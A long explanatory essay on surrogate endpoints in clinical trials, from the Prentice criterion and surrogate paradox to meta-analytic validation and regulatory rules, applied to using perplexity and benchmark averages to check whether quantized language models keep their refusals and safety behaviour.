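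### A perfect correlate that misleads

A surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true outcome and still be invalid. Baker and Kramer (2003) wrote *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* to correct the belief that a very high correlation in each group of an earlier trial justifies relying on the surrogate in a new one.

Suppose that higher values are better for both measurements. In untreated patients, the outcome always equals the surrogate. In treated patients, it always equals the surrogate minus 5. Three patients from each group might look like this:

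| | Surrogate values | Outcomes | Mean surrogate | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 8, 10, 12 | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Treated | 11, 13, 15 | 6, 8, 10 | 13 | 8 |

In each group, the surrogate predicts the outcome without error, so the correlation is 1. The treatment raises the surrogate by 3 points but lowers the outcome by 2. Investigators who saw only the surrogate would recommend a harmful treatment.

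The error arises because correlation measures how closely patients' values follow a line, and the two groups follow different lines. A patient with a surrogate value of 12 has an outcome of 12 without treatment and 7 with it. The Prentice criterion requires the two lines to coincide. The total effect is −2 and the adjusted effect is −5, so the proportion explained is 1 − (−5/−2) = −1.5, despite the perfect correlation.

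The example also works when treatment doesn't change the surrogate. If treated patients had a mean surrogate value of 10, the same as untreated patients, their mean outcome would be 5 instead of 10.

Baker and Kramer drew lines with different slopes in their diagram, and they note that different intercepts, as in the table, lead to similar results. Investigators who knew both lines in advance could still predict the outcome correctly. But they would have to estimate the lines from earlier trials, and each earlier treatment is likely to have its own line.

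Different slopes can arise even when every case of the disease passes through the surrogate. Most colorectal cancers are thought to develop from adenomas, which are benign growths in the bowel, and two trials published in 2003 found that aspirin reduced adenomas. Baker and Kramer argue that this does not establish that aspirin prevents cancer, because only some adenomas can become cancerous and a drug might mainly prevent the others.

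For example, suppose that 40% of untreated patients have adenomas, a quarter of those patients have the dangerous kind, and a fifth of the dangerous cases become cancer, so 2% of all untreated patients get cancer. If a drug reduces the share with adenomas to 30%, but half of those patients have the dangerous kind and a fifth of the dangerous cases still become cancer, then 3% of treated patients get cancer. Cancer increases even though fewer patients have adenomas and every cancer develops from an adenoma.

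A trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer raised the same concern. Fewer men developed prostate cancer on the drug than on placebo, but a larger share of the cancers in the drug group were high-grade, the kind more likely to kill. Researchers could not tell from the number of cancers alone whether the drug would prevent deaths.

### Principal stratification

The Prentice criterion has another weakness, even in a large trial. Randomization makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but the criterion compares treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value after treatment, and those patients may have differed before it.

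Suppose a drug lowers everyone's systolic pressure by 20. Treated patients with a pressure of 140 would have had 160 without the drug. The criterion compares them with untreated patients whose pressure is also 140. If years of higher pressure have already damaged the treated patients' arteries, these patients may have more strokes than the untreated ones, even though the drug does no harm.

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this called *principal stratification*. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that it starts from *potential outcomes*, the results a patient would have under each treatment. Every patient has two potential values of the surrogate, one with the drug and one without. A *principal stratum* is a group of patients who share the same pair of values. If blood pressure is simply high or normal, there are four:

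| Pressure without the drug | Pressure with the drug | Effect on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | None |
| Normal | Normal | None |
| High | Normal | Improvement |
| Normal | High | Worsening |

A patient's stratum doesn't depend on which treatment they receive, so it can be used like a baseline characteristic such as age or sex. Within a stratum, randomization still makes treated and untreated patients comparable.

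Frangakis and Rubin required a good surrogate to have *causal necessity*, which means that a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it affects the surrogate. In the table, this means the drug must not change how common strokes are among patients whose blood pressure would be high either way, or among those whose pressure would be normal either way. If 5% of the first group would have a stroke without the drug and 8% with it, the surrogate fails.

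The team with the 4-bit copy needs causal necessity, but a drug company also needs a change in the surrogate to imply a change in the outcome. Peter Gilbert and Michael Hudgens added a condition for this called *average causal sufficiency*, which is described in Wolfson and Henn's *Hard, harder, hardest* (2014). It requires that a large enough effect on the surrogate always come with some effect on the average risk of the true outcome. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens also proposed a graph that shows how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome.

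Investigators can never see both potential outcomes, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. A treated patient with normal pressure might have had either high or normal pressure without the drug. These possibilities put the patient in different strata, and the trial's data can't distinguish them. Enrolling more patients doesn't help, because investigators see only one value for each new patient too.

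Investigators need further assumptions to identify any patient's stratum. If they assume that the drug never raises anyone's pressure, a treated patient with high pressure must belong to the always-high stratum, and an untreated patient with normal pressure must belong to the always-normal stratum. Every other patient's stratum remains uncertain, and the trial can't confirm the assumption for individual patients.

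Vaccine trials are somewhat easier. If the surrogate is an immune response that nobody has without the vaccine, investigators know every participant's untreated value in advance. But as Wolfson and Henn point out, investigators still don't know how strongly each placebo recipient would have responded to the vaccine. They therefore can't tell which placebo recipients to compare with the strong responders.

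This problem largely doesn't arise with language models, because a team can send the same prompt to the original model and the 4-bit copy and record both replies. Some random variation between runs remains.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet the definitions based on the Prentice criterion and on principal stratification.

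Later work often uses the term more loosely, for cases where the surrogate is merely associated with better outcomes. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way and cites drugs like those in CAST as an example. It also describes three routes to the paradox, drawing on 2013 work by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele.

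**A direct harmful effect** of the treatment, one that does not pass through the surrogate, may outweigh the good the treatment does through the surrogate, as may have happened with torcetrapib. The perfect correlate could be an example, if the treatment adds 3 points through the surrogate and takes away 5 directly. Hormone therapy after menopause is a likely real example. Estrogen combined with progestin lowered cholesterol, and doctors expected it to protect the heart, but a large randomized trial found that it increased cardiac events. Baker and Kramer suggest that it may have made blood in the coronary arteries more likely to clot.

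**Confounding.** A common cause may make the surrogate and the outcome correlate, as may be true of HDL. The numbers for the perfect correlate could also arise this way, without any direct effect of the treatment on the outcome. Suppose patients in better underlying health have higher surrogate values and better outcomes, but each extra point on the surrogate lowers the outcome by two-thirds of a point. If good health improves the outcome enough, the surrogate and the outcome will still rise together among untreated patients. A treatment that raises the surrogate by 3 points will then lower the outcome by 2.

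These two explanations can produce identical data. If the harm is direct, another drug that raises the surrogate without the side effect should help patients, but if the correlation comes from confounding, that drug would harm them as well. Randomizing patients to the treatment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't randomize their surrogate values.

**Transitivity can fail** when the treatment improves the surrogate in some people but the outcome depends on the surrogate in others. For example, among 100 patients, a drug might improve the surrogate in 60 whose survival doesn't depend on it and worsen it in 20 whose survival does. The surrogate improves on balance, and a better surrogate never hurts anyone, but the drug can only reduce survival.

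The same thing can happen when everyone's outcome depends on the surrogate, but a one-level change matters more at some levels than at others. Suppose 10% of patients survive at a low level, 80% at a middle level and 90% at a high level, whatever treatment they receive. Without treatment, everyone is at the middle level. A treatment moves 60% of patients up to the high level and 40% down to the low one. If the levels are scored 1, 2 and 3, the average rises from 2 to 2.2, but survival falls from 80% to 58%. All four of Prentice's conditions hold. The average misleads because moving down from the middle level lowers a patient's chance of survival by 70 percentage points, while moving up raises it by only 10.

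Researchers are still looking for ways to identify the kinds of patients for whom a surrogate is strong enough. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* proposes one method and applies it to two measures of blood sugar.

VanderWeele turned the three routes into questions that investigators can ask before relying on a surrogate. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, note that answering "probably not" to all three gives some confidence that the surrogate points in the right direction. Answering "yes" to one doesn't prove that the surrogate is invalid, since a small direct harm, for example, might not outweigh the benefit. The answers also depend on background knowledge about the treatment and the disease, which may be wrong. Given what was known before CAST, many cardiologists would have answered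 "probably not".

The same questions apply to the 4-bit copy. Quantization might damage refusals through a path that barely affects perplexity. Perplexity and refusals might be correlated across models only because better-resourced developers improve both. The text on which perplexity changes might have little to do with the prompts that matter for refusals. Engineers don't yet understand models well enough to answer these questions confidently by reasoning alone.

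VanderWeele concluded that the best protection against the paradox was to study the surrogate across several trials, according to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues. A single trial gives only one effect on the surrogate and one on the true outcome, so it cannot show whether treatments that change the surrogate more also change the outcome more.

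## Criteria across many trials and what regulators accept, 1997 to 2026

In the late 1990s, statisticians began to treat a whole trial, rather than a patient, as the unit of evidence about a surrogate. In *Meta-analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, Daniels and Hughes (1997) gave the practical reason that investigators would usually stop a trial before it produced strong enough evidence to estimate the proportion explained. The proportion is also of little use when a drug changes the surrogate a great deal but clearly has no effect on the outcome, which is one of the most informative cases.

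Their data on AIDS drugs show that a single comparison can settle little about whether a surrogate is good. They collected 15 trials that recorded both CD4 counts and progression to AIDS or death. One trial compared two doses of didanosine with zidovudine, the standard treatment. The lower dose raised the average CD4 count by 22 relative to zidovudine and cut the rate of AIDS or death by 30%. The higher dose raised the count by 16, but the rate of AIDS or death was 20% higher than on zidovudine, a difference that could be due to chance. CD4 count therefore looks like a good surrogate at the lower dose but a bad one at the higher dose.

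Buyse and Molenberghs faced a similar limit with their relative effect. Using that ratio to predict a new drug's benefit means drawing a line through one point and assuming it also passes through zero. With many trials, investigators can plot a point for each and check whether a line fits.

### The two-stage method

In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000), Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues turned this idea into what became the main method for validating surrogates. The method uses individual patients' records from several randomized trials.

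In the first stage, investigators compare the treated and untreated groups within each trial, once on the surrogate and once on the true outcome. For patient *j* in trial *i*, with *Z* equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, the model is

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

Here α<sub>i</sub> is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and β<sub>i</sub> is its effect on the true outcome. The μ terms are the averages among untreated patients, and the ε terms are each patient's deviation from their own group's average.

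In the second stage, the patients drop out of view and each trial becomes a single point, with α<sub>i</sub> on the horizontal axis and β<sub>i</sub> on the vertical. Investigators fit a line through the points:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + e_i$$

Each stage gives a value of *R*², the squared correlation between two quantities, which runs from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one):

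$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \text{corr}(\varepsilon_{Sij}, \varepsilon_{Tij})^2, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \text{corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2$$

The individual-level *R*² measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome among patients on the same treatment in the same trial. The trial-level *R*² measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A drug company that wants to use the effect on the surrogate in place of the effect on the outcome needs *trial-level surrogacy*, meaning a trial-level *R*² close to 1.

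The intercept γ<sub>0</sub> is the predicted effect on the true outcome when the treatment hasn't changed the surrogate. Daniels and Hughes, who used a similar line, expected it to be zero for a good surrogate. A different value would mean that the treatments affect patients in some way the surrogate doesn't reflect. The intercept and the scatter of the points around it matter more than the slope to anyone who, like the team with the 4-bit copy, wants to infer from an unchanged surrogate that the true outcome is also unchanged.

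Buyse and colleagues tried the method on advanced ovarian cancer, asking whether the time until the cancer progressed could replace survival time. They had only four trials, too few for a regression, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a small trial, which gave 50 points. The individual-level *R*² was 0.89 and the trial-level *R*² was 0.94. They also used the two larger trials to predict a smaller trial's effect on survival from its effect on time to progression. The predicted effect on the logarithm of survival time was 0.17, and the observed effect was 0.14. The surrogate would have saved little time, however, because most patients died within a year of progression.

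The same method gave a clearer result in the macular degeneration trial, where the proportion explained had been too imprecise to support a conclusion. Across 36 treatment centers, the trial-level *R*² was 0.69 and the individual-level *R*² was 0.48. Buyse and colleagues judged both too low to justify using sight at six months in place of sight at one year.

The method works only if treatment effects differ between trials. If every drug had the same effect, the points would cluster together and no line could be fitted through them. Chance errors can also create a false correlation, because the same patients supply both estimates. A trial that happens to put healthier people on the new drug will overstate both effects. In the lecture slides *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, Burzykowski warns that when the true outcome is rare, the correlation across trials may reflect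 mostly these shared errors. Investigators can correct for them if they know how strongly the errors are correlated, which again requires individual patients' records.

### A surrogate that works for patients and fails for trials

Some women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery to shrink the tumor. If the surgeon then finds no remaining invasive cancer, the patient has had a *pathological complete response*. Doctors have long known that these patients do better. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients that tested whether the response could also serve as a surrogate.

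Individual patients with a complete response had recurrence and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). Across trials, however, how much a treatment raised the response rate barely predicted how much it delayed recurrence (*R*² = 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

Direct effects of the drugs and common causes, such as a less aggressive tumor, could both produce this pattern. According to the 2022 review, arguably the most important explanation is that doctors act on the surrogate. If a patient's tumor has not disappeared, her doctor may prescribe stronger treatment after surgery. More patients in the group with the lower response rate then get the stronger treatment, so that group's survival may catch up. This can erase the relationship across trials even if the first treatment affects survival only through the surrogate.

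Critics of the pooled analysis objected that 12 trials were too few, that the patients had different subtypes of breast cancer, and that the treatments varied too much from trial to trial. These are fair reasons to doubt that the true *R*² is as low as 0.03. Some critics also argued that the association among patients was enough to accept the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reject this because, even if the pooled analysis were worthless, an association among patients would not show how a new treatment affects recurrence.

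Another breast cancer surrogate, *disease-free survival*, has done much better in early HER2-positive disease, a subtype with its own targeted drugs. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, its trial-level *R*² for overall survival was 0.85 after the investigators left out one outlying trial. It takes about 13 years for 20% of these patients to die, but only about six for 20% to have a recurrence or die, so the surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

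### The surrogate threshold effect

Investigators can't easily tell from an *R*² of 0.85 whether a particular drug will help. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a more practical number, the *surrogate threshold effect*, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets investigators predict a nonzero effect on the true outcome.

Investigators can read the threshold off the plot of trials. They draw a band around the fitted line that should contain the point for a new trial 95% of the time. If benefit runs upward and to the right, the threshold is where the bottom of the band crosses zero. To the right of the threshold, the whole predicted range for the true outcome is a benefit.

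Burzykowski's slides list the results of ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, with 3,089 patients, which allow a worked example. The surrogate is *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or spreads or the patient dies, and the true outcome is overall survival. On a logarithmic scale the line has a slope of 0.82 and passes almost exactly through zero, so a drug's effect on survival is typically about four fifths of its effect on progression. An ordinary regression on the ten points, with equal weight for each trial, gives these predictions:

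| Hazard ratio for progression or death in a new trial | Predicted hazard ratio for death | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no effect) | 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 to 1.07 |
| 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.95 |

The threshold is a hazard ratio of about 0.74. A drug that cuts the rate of progression or death by 20% will probably prolong survival, but the interval still includes a small harm. A 30% cut is enough to meet the threshold. Since a new trial measures its effect on progression with some error, a cautious reader would want the whole confidence interval for that effect to lie below 0.74.

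The first row matters for claims of no change because, even with a very high correlation across its ten trials (*R*² = 0.93), a new drug with no effect on progression could, by this calculation, change the death rate by anything from a 23% reduction to a 29% increase. That range is probably too wide, because the regression treats each trial's chance error as real disagreement between the effects on progression and death. When Burzykowski corrected for those errors, *R*² rose to 0.98, which would narrow the range and bring the threshold closer to 1.

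However, the high correlation depends heavily on one of the ten trials. In that trial of 148 patients, the drug cut the rate of progression or death by 75% and the death rate by 70%. Without it, the uncorrected *R*² falls from 0.93 to 0.55 and the threshold from 0.74 to about 0.69.

### Where a validated surrogate applies

Whether a surrogate endpoint is valid can depend on the disease. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an Institute for Progress policy essay on drug development, reports that progression-free survival is highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer but predicts it poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, then withdrew that approval after further studies found no effect on overall survival.

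Even in colorectal cancer, the surrogate predicted survival well only for a period. Buyse and colleagues report in their 2022 review that a later analysis of 22 trials found a much weaker relationship between the same surrogate and survival than the first ten trials had shown. After progression, patients in the earlier trials could only receive more treatment based on fluorouracil, the standard drug of the time. As other effective drugs became available, what happened after progression probably had more influence on how long patients lived.

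| Surrogate and true outcome | Setting | Trial-level *R*² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Progression-free survival for overall survival | Advanced colorectal cancer, 10 older trials | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free survival for overall survival | Advanced colorectal cancer, 22 later trials | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
| Disease-free survival for overall survival | Early HER2-positive breast cancer | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
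| Complete response for event-free survival | Operable breast cancer | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |

The true outcome matters too. Evidence that a surrogate predicts recurrence doesn't show that it predicts death.

New kinds of treatment pose the hardest problem, because a drug that works in a new way may have effects that none of the earlier drugs had. Buyse and colleagues acknowledged in 2000 that applying a line fitted to earlier trials to a new treatment takes a "leap of faith", based mainly on biology. They argued that the relationship is more likely to hold in the next case if it has held across different patients, trial designs and treatments. Blood pressure has such a record, but torcetrapib shows that predictions for a new treatment can still be wrong.

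*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how useful a surrogate would be in a new population where only baseline characteristics, such as age, are known. Because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, the method computes the surrogate's usefulness under the worst case the data allow. If the data are compatible with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the estimate shrinks toward zero. The method assumes that patients with the same baseline characteristics would respond the same way in both populations, so it doesn't cover a new drug.

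### What regulators and payers require

Two kinds of agency decide whether patients get a drug, and they need different things from a surrogate. Weir and Taylor explain that a licensing body such as the FDA mainly asks whether the drug works, so a clear improvement on an accepted surrogate may be enough. A body that decides whether a health system should pay also needs to know the size of the benefit, to weigh it against the price. Trials that measure surrogates tend to make that benefit look larger. In one comparison of 185 trials, they reported effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than trials that measured outcomes important to patients.

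Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which advises on drugs for the public insurance system, has the most explicit rule. For high validity, it requires the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation to be at least 0.85 (*R*² of 0.72). It does not accept a surrogate when a reliable study shows a correlation of 0.7 or less (*R*² of 0.49). It also discusses using the surrogate threshold effect.

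By the stricter standard, progression-free survival in colorectal cancer would have passed on the ten older trials and failed on the 22 later ones. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer narrowly misses because the lower end of its interval is 0.67, which puts it in a middle category between the two cut-offs. Complete response would fail outright because its whole interval lies below 0.49. Few agencies have adopted a rule like this. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 73 health technology assessment agencies in which only 29 had guidance that mentioned surrogates and only IQWiG discussed numerical cut-offs.

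The FDA uses a more flexible standard. Its *accelerated approval* program, created in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic, lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to verify the predicted benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't complete it. The FDA accepts complete response in breast cancer on these terms, despite its trial-level *R*² of 0.03. Buyse and colleagues find this ambiguous as a judgment about surrogacy but defensible in practice, because the agency still requires long-term results before it grants full approval.

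The FDA also grants ordinary approvals on surrogates. Weir and Taylor describe a review of 194 cancer drug approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. Fewer than half went through the accelerated program. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of the approvals, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%. Approvals without a documented correlation rested on biology and precedent, though the surrogate may still be good, since nobody may have done the analysis.

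In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which required the FDA to publish a list of the surrogates it accepts and to set up a public process for qualifying new ones. To qualify a surrogate, researchers must show across multiple randomized trials that effects on it predict effects on the true outcome, much as in the two-stage method. On December 19, 2025, the FDA qualified bone mineral density for osteoporosis trials, after an effort that began in 2013 and used data from earlier trials. According to the Institute for Progress, only four other surrogates were then moving through the process. Even with a qualified surrogate, a drug can increase bone density without reducing fractures, as the fluoride trial showed.

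Surrogates on the published list are not required to pass such a test. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Confirming Hope* notes that the list has more than 200 entries and does not indicate how strong the evidence for each one is. Drug developers still treat a listing as a sign that the FDA will accept the surrogate. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published analysis that pooled trials to compare treatment effects on the surrogate and on patients. Only three of the 37 had consistently strong associations.

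### Earlier drugs or ineffective ones

Supporters of surrogates argue that waiting for the true outcome also harms patients. If disease-free survival can show within six years what overall survival would show in 13, patients get a useful drug years sooner. Shorter trials also change which drugs companies develop. In a 2015 study cited by the Institute for Progress, 92% of blood cancer approvals relied on surrogates, compared with 53% for solid tumors, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. These figures are good evidence that surrogates attract investment, but they don't show that the resulting drugs help patients.

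Critics point to drugs that reached patients on weak surrogates and stayed in use. A Federation of American Scientists memo describes eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA approved it in 2016, against the advice of its scientific staff, because it slightly raised levels of a muscle protein. The agency then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. When the memo appeared, no completed study had confirmed a benefit from any of the four.

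The best-known case is aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. The agency's statisticians had found no association between the change in amyloid and patients' results in the drug's main trials. Medicare restricted coverage of the drug, which cost $56,000 a year at launch, and the manufacturer eventually withdrew it. The Institute for Progress, which favors wider use of good surrogates, calls the case unusually egregious, but adds that cancer drugs typically stay on the market and keep their insurance coverage even when later trials find no improvement in survival.

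Both sides want the FDA to recheck the surrogates it has already accepted and want public money for the analyses. A company whose drug is already on sale has little reason to pay for a study that might discredit the surrogate behind it, and a competitor could use a newly validated surrogate for free. The two sides differ mainly on whether slow validation or lax acceptance does more damage.

For a fatal disease with no treatment, approving a drug based on a plausible surrogate may be a reasonable risk even without evidence from earlier trials, if the confirmatory trial finishes and the regulator acts on the result. The risk is much harder to justify when patients already have a good treatment, because they could lose a known benefit in exchange for a predicted one.

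## Perplexity and benchmark averages as checks on modified models, 2022 to 2024

Developers of compressed language models settled on perplexity as a surrogate largely by convention, without a regulator requiring it. Two influential papers on quantization show how this happened.

### How perplexity became the usual evidence

By 2022, the largest openly available language models were too big for most people to run. OPT-175B, with 175 billion weights, needed five high-end graphics processors in its 16-bit form. Simply rounding the weights to 8 bits worked well, but rounding them to 3 or 4 bits did much more damage. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that rounds each layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error, so that the layer's outputs stay close to the original ones on a small sample of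 web text.

The evaluation relied mainly on perplexity, measured on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on two other text collections. It also included four *zero-shot* benchmarks, in which the model saw no worked examples first. One of these, LAMBADA, asks a model for the last word of a passage.

| Version of OPT-175B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 8.34 | 75.6% |
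| GPTQ, 4 bits | 8.37 | 76.8% |
| Simple rounding, 4 bits | 10.54 | 71.3% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 8.68 | 76.2% |
| Simple rounding, 3 bits | About 7,300 | 0% |

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) observed that a small fraction of a model's weights, 1% or less, matter far more than the others. Its method identifies these weights by the size of the values they multiply, then scales them up before rounding so that they lose less precision. At 4 bits, the method raised the perplexity of Meta's Llama-2-7B from 5.47 to 5.60. Lin and colleagues relied mainly on perplexity because earlier papers had done so and they considered it a stable measure of model performance. They also tested mathematics, coding and image description, and had GPT-4 compare answers from quantized and original versions of the chat model Vicuna on 80 questions.

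Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Google and Amazon adopted AWQ in their tools. Papers on new compression methods kept reporting much the same evidence. *LLMCBench* (2024), a benchmark for compression methods, noted that comparisons between methods left out trustworthiness. Felicio's *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) still described accuracy and perplexity as the usual basis for comparison.

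Neither the GPTQ paper nor the AWQ paper tested refusals. Frantar and colleagues had little reason to, because the models they compressed had been trained only to predict text, not to refuse requests. The practice of checking compressed models by perplexity and benchmark averages therefore began with such models, and developers later applied it to chat models trained to refuse. In their ethics statement, Frantar and colleagues did call for a thorough study of how compression affects measures other than accuracy, especially bias.

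### What perplexity does well

Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and two teams that use the same text and settings should get nearly the same number. It also reveals severe damage, since a model with a perplexity of 7,300 can neither help with a request nor refuse it coherently.

Perplexity tests catch some damage that would be hard to predict. Larger models usually tolerate rounding better, but simple 4-bit rounding raised the perplexity of the 66-billion-weight OPT model from 9.34 to 110, while that of the 30-billion-weight model rose only from 9.56 to 10.98. A team that relied on the general trend would have released a broken model, but a quick perplexity test would have revealed the problem first.

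The AWQ paper contains evidence that the damage from rounding can depend on the text a model is tested on. This weakens a reasonable argument that perplexity should detect subtler harm, which is that rounding isn't aimed at any particular behavior, so its damage might spread over everything a model does and show up in a sensitive test on ordinary text. Lin and colleagues used GPTQ to make two 3-bit copies of a smaller OPT model, adjusting one on biomedical abstracts and the other on business emails. The first copy had lower perplexity on abstracts (32.5 against 34.8) but higher perplexity on emails (50.4 against 45.5). A team that tested only on abstracts would have chosen the copy that was worse on emails.

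### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, looked at individual answers instead of totals. They quantized five chat models from the Llama-2 and Yi families in up to six ways and counted *flips*, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are some of their results on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark:

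| Model and method | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, GPTQ, 8-bit | 63.2% | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| Yi-6B, bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 63.0% | 0.00 | 3.6% |
| Llama-2-70B, GPTQ, 4-bit | 63.2% | −0.45 | 4.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, AWQ, 4-bit | 53.5% | −0.15 | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 47.2% | −1.51 | 10.7% |

In the AWQ-quantized copy of Llama-2-13B, about 3.3% of all answers changed from right to wrong and 3.1% changed from wrong to right. This balance is surprising because a right answer that changes must become wrong, while a wrong answer that changes can move to any of three other options, only one of which is correct.

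Dutta and colleagues explain the changed answers by the model's confidence. When a model answers correctly, its top option usually has a much higher probability than the second, and when it answers incorrectly the gap is smaller. Rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, which is more likely to change the top option when the gap is small. The AWQ copy changed 14.6% of the original's wrong answers but only 6.0% of its right ones. Just under half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the one in three expected if the remaining options were equally likely.

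This explanation gives no reason to expect that changes in refusals will balance in the same way. If a chat model refuses nearly every harmful request in a test, almost any change in its behavior will be from refusing to complying.

Perplexity can hide changes for a similar reason, since some tokens become more likely and others less. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommended reporting *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares the two models' whole probability distributions. If the original gives each possible next token *v* a probability *p*(*v*) and the copy gives it *q*(*v*), the divergence at that point in the text is

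$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so changes at different points in a text can't cancel when a developer averages them. In the earlier three-token example, a quantized copy doubled one token's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 and halved another's from 1/8 to 1/16, and perplexity stayed at 4. If the other possible tokens at each point kept the same probabilities relative to each other, the KL divergences at the three points are 0, 0.131 and 0.026, which average 0.052.

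In a more extreme demonstration, Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 however much noise they added, while KL divergence rose from 0 to 5.67 and the share of tokens predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. This demonstration overstates the weakness of perplexity, because the noisy probabilities no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them to do so would normally have raised perplexity. The evidence from real quantized models is milder. Increases and decreases in their token probabilities roughly balanced, so the average changed less than the individual values did.

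To see whether flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six quantized copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Some copies of smaller models beat their originals, which the researchers attributed to grading noise. Noise may also explain part of the losses, since the 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-2-70B lost 0.21 points even though it flipped almost none of its MMLU answers. The researchers describe flips only as a warning that two models differ, which may or may not make answers visibly worse.

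Later work confirmed that flips are common and extended the finding to social bias. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones, which fits the explanation that flips happen when two answers have nearly equal probability.

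KL divergence has been less reliable for comparing results between papers. Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and counted how often a copy's most likely next token differed from the original's. For a given KL divergence, the number of changes varied fourfold depending on the model and the text. *Total variation*, the amount of probability that the copy moves from some tokens to others, was a better guide. A copy that moves 5% of its probability on average will typically have a different top token at about 5% of the points in the text. Felicio also cites a 2026 study in which KL divergence tracked how much two models disagreed but not in which direction. A team that relied on it could learn that a copy behaves differently without learning whether it had become less safe.

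### Safety tests on pruned and quantized models

In 2024, two groups measured aspects of safety directly. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compressed two sizes each of Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They made 35 compressed versions of each model, using four pruning methods and three quantization methods. They tested for toxic language, social bias, truthfulness and differences between dialects, but not for refusals.

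Toxicity scores fell in the most heavily pruned models because these models no longer produced recognizable English and the classifiers counted nonsense as harmless. Perplexity had risen sharply in these models, so at that level of pruning it was a better warning sign than the safety test.

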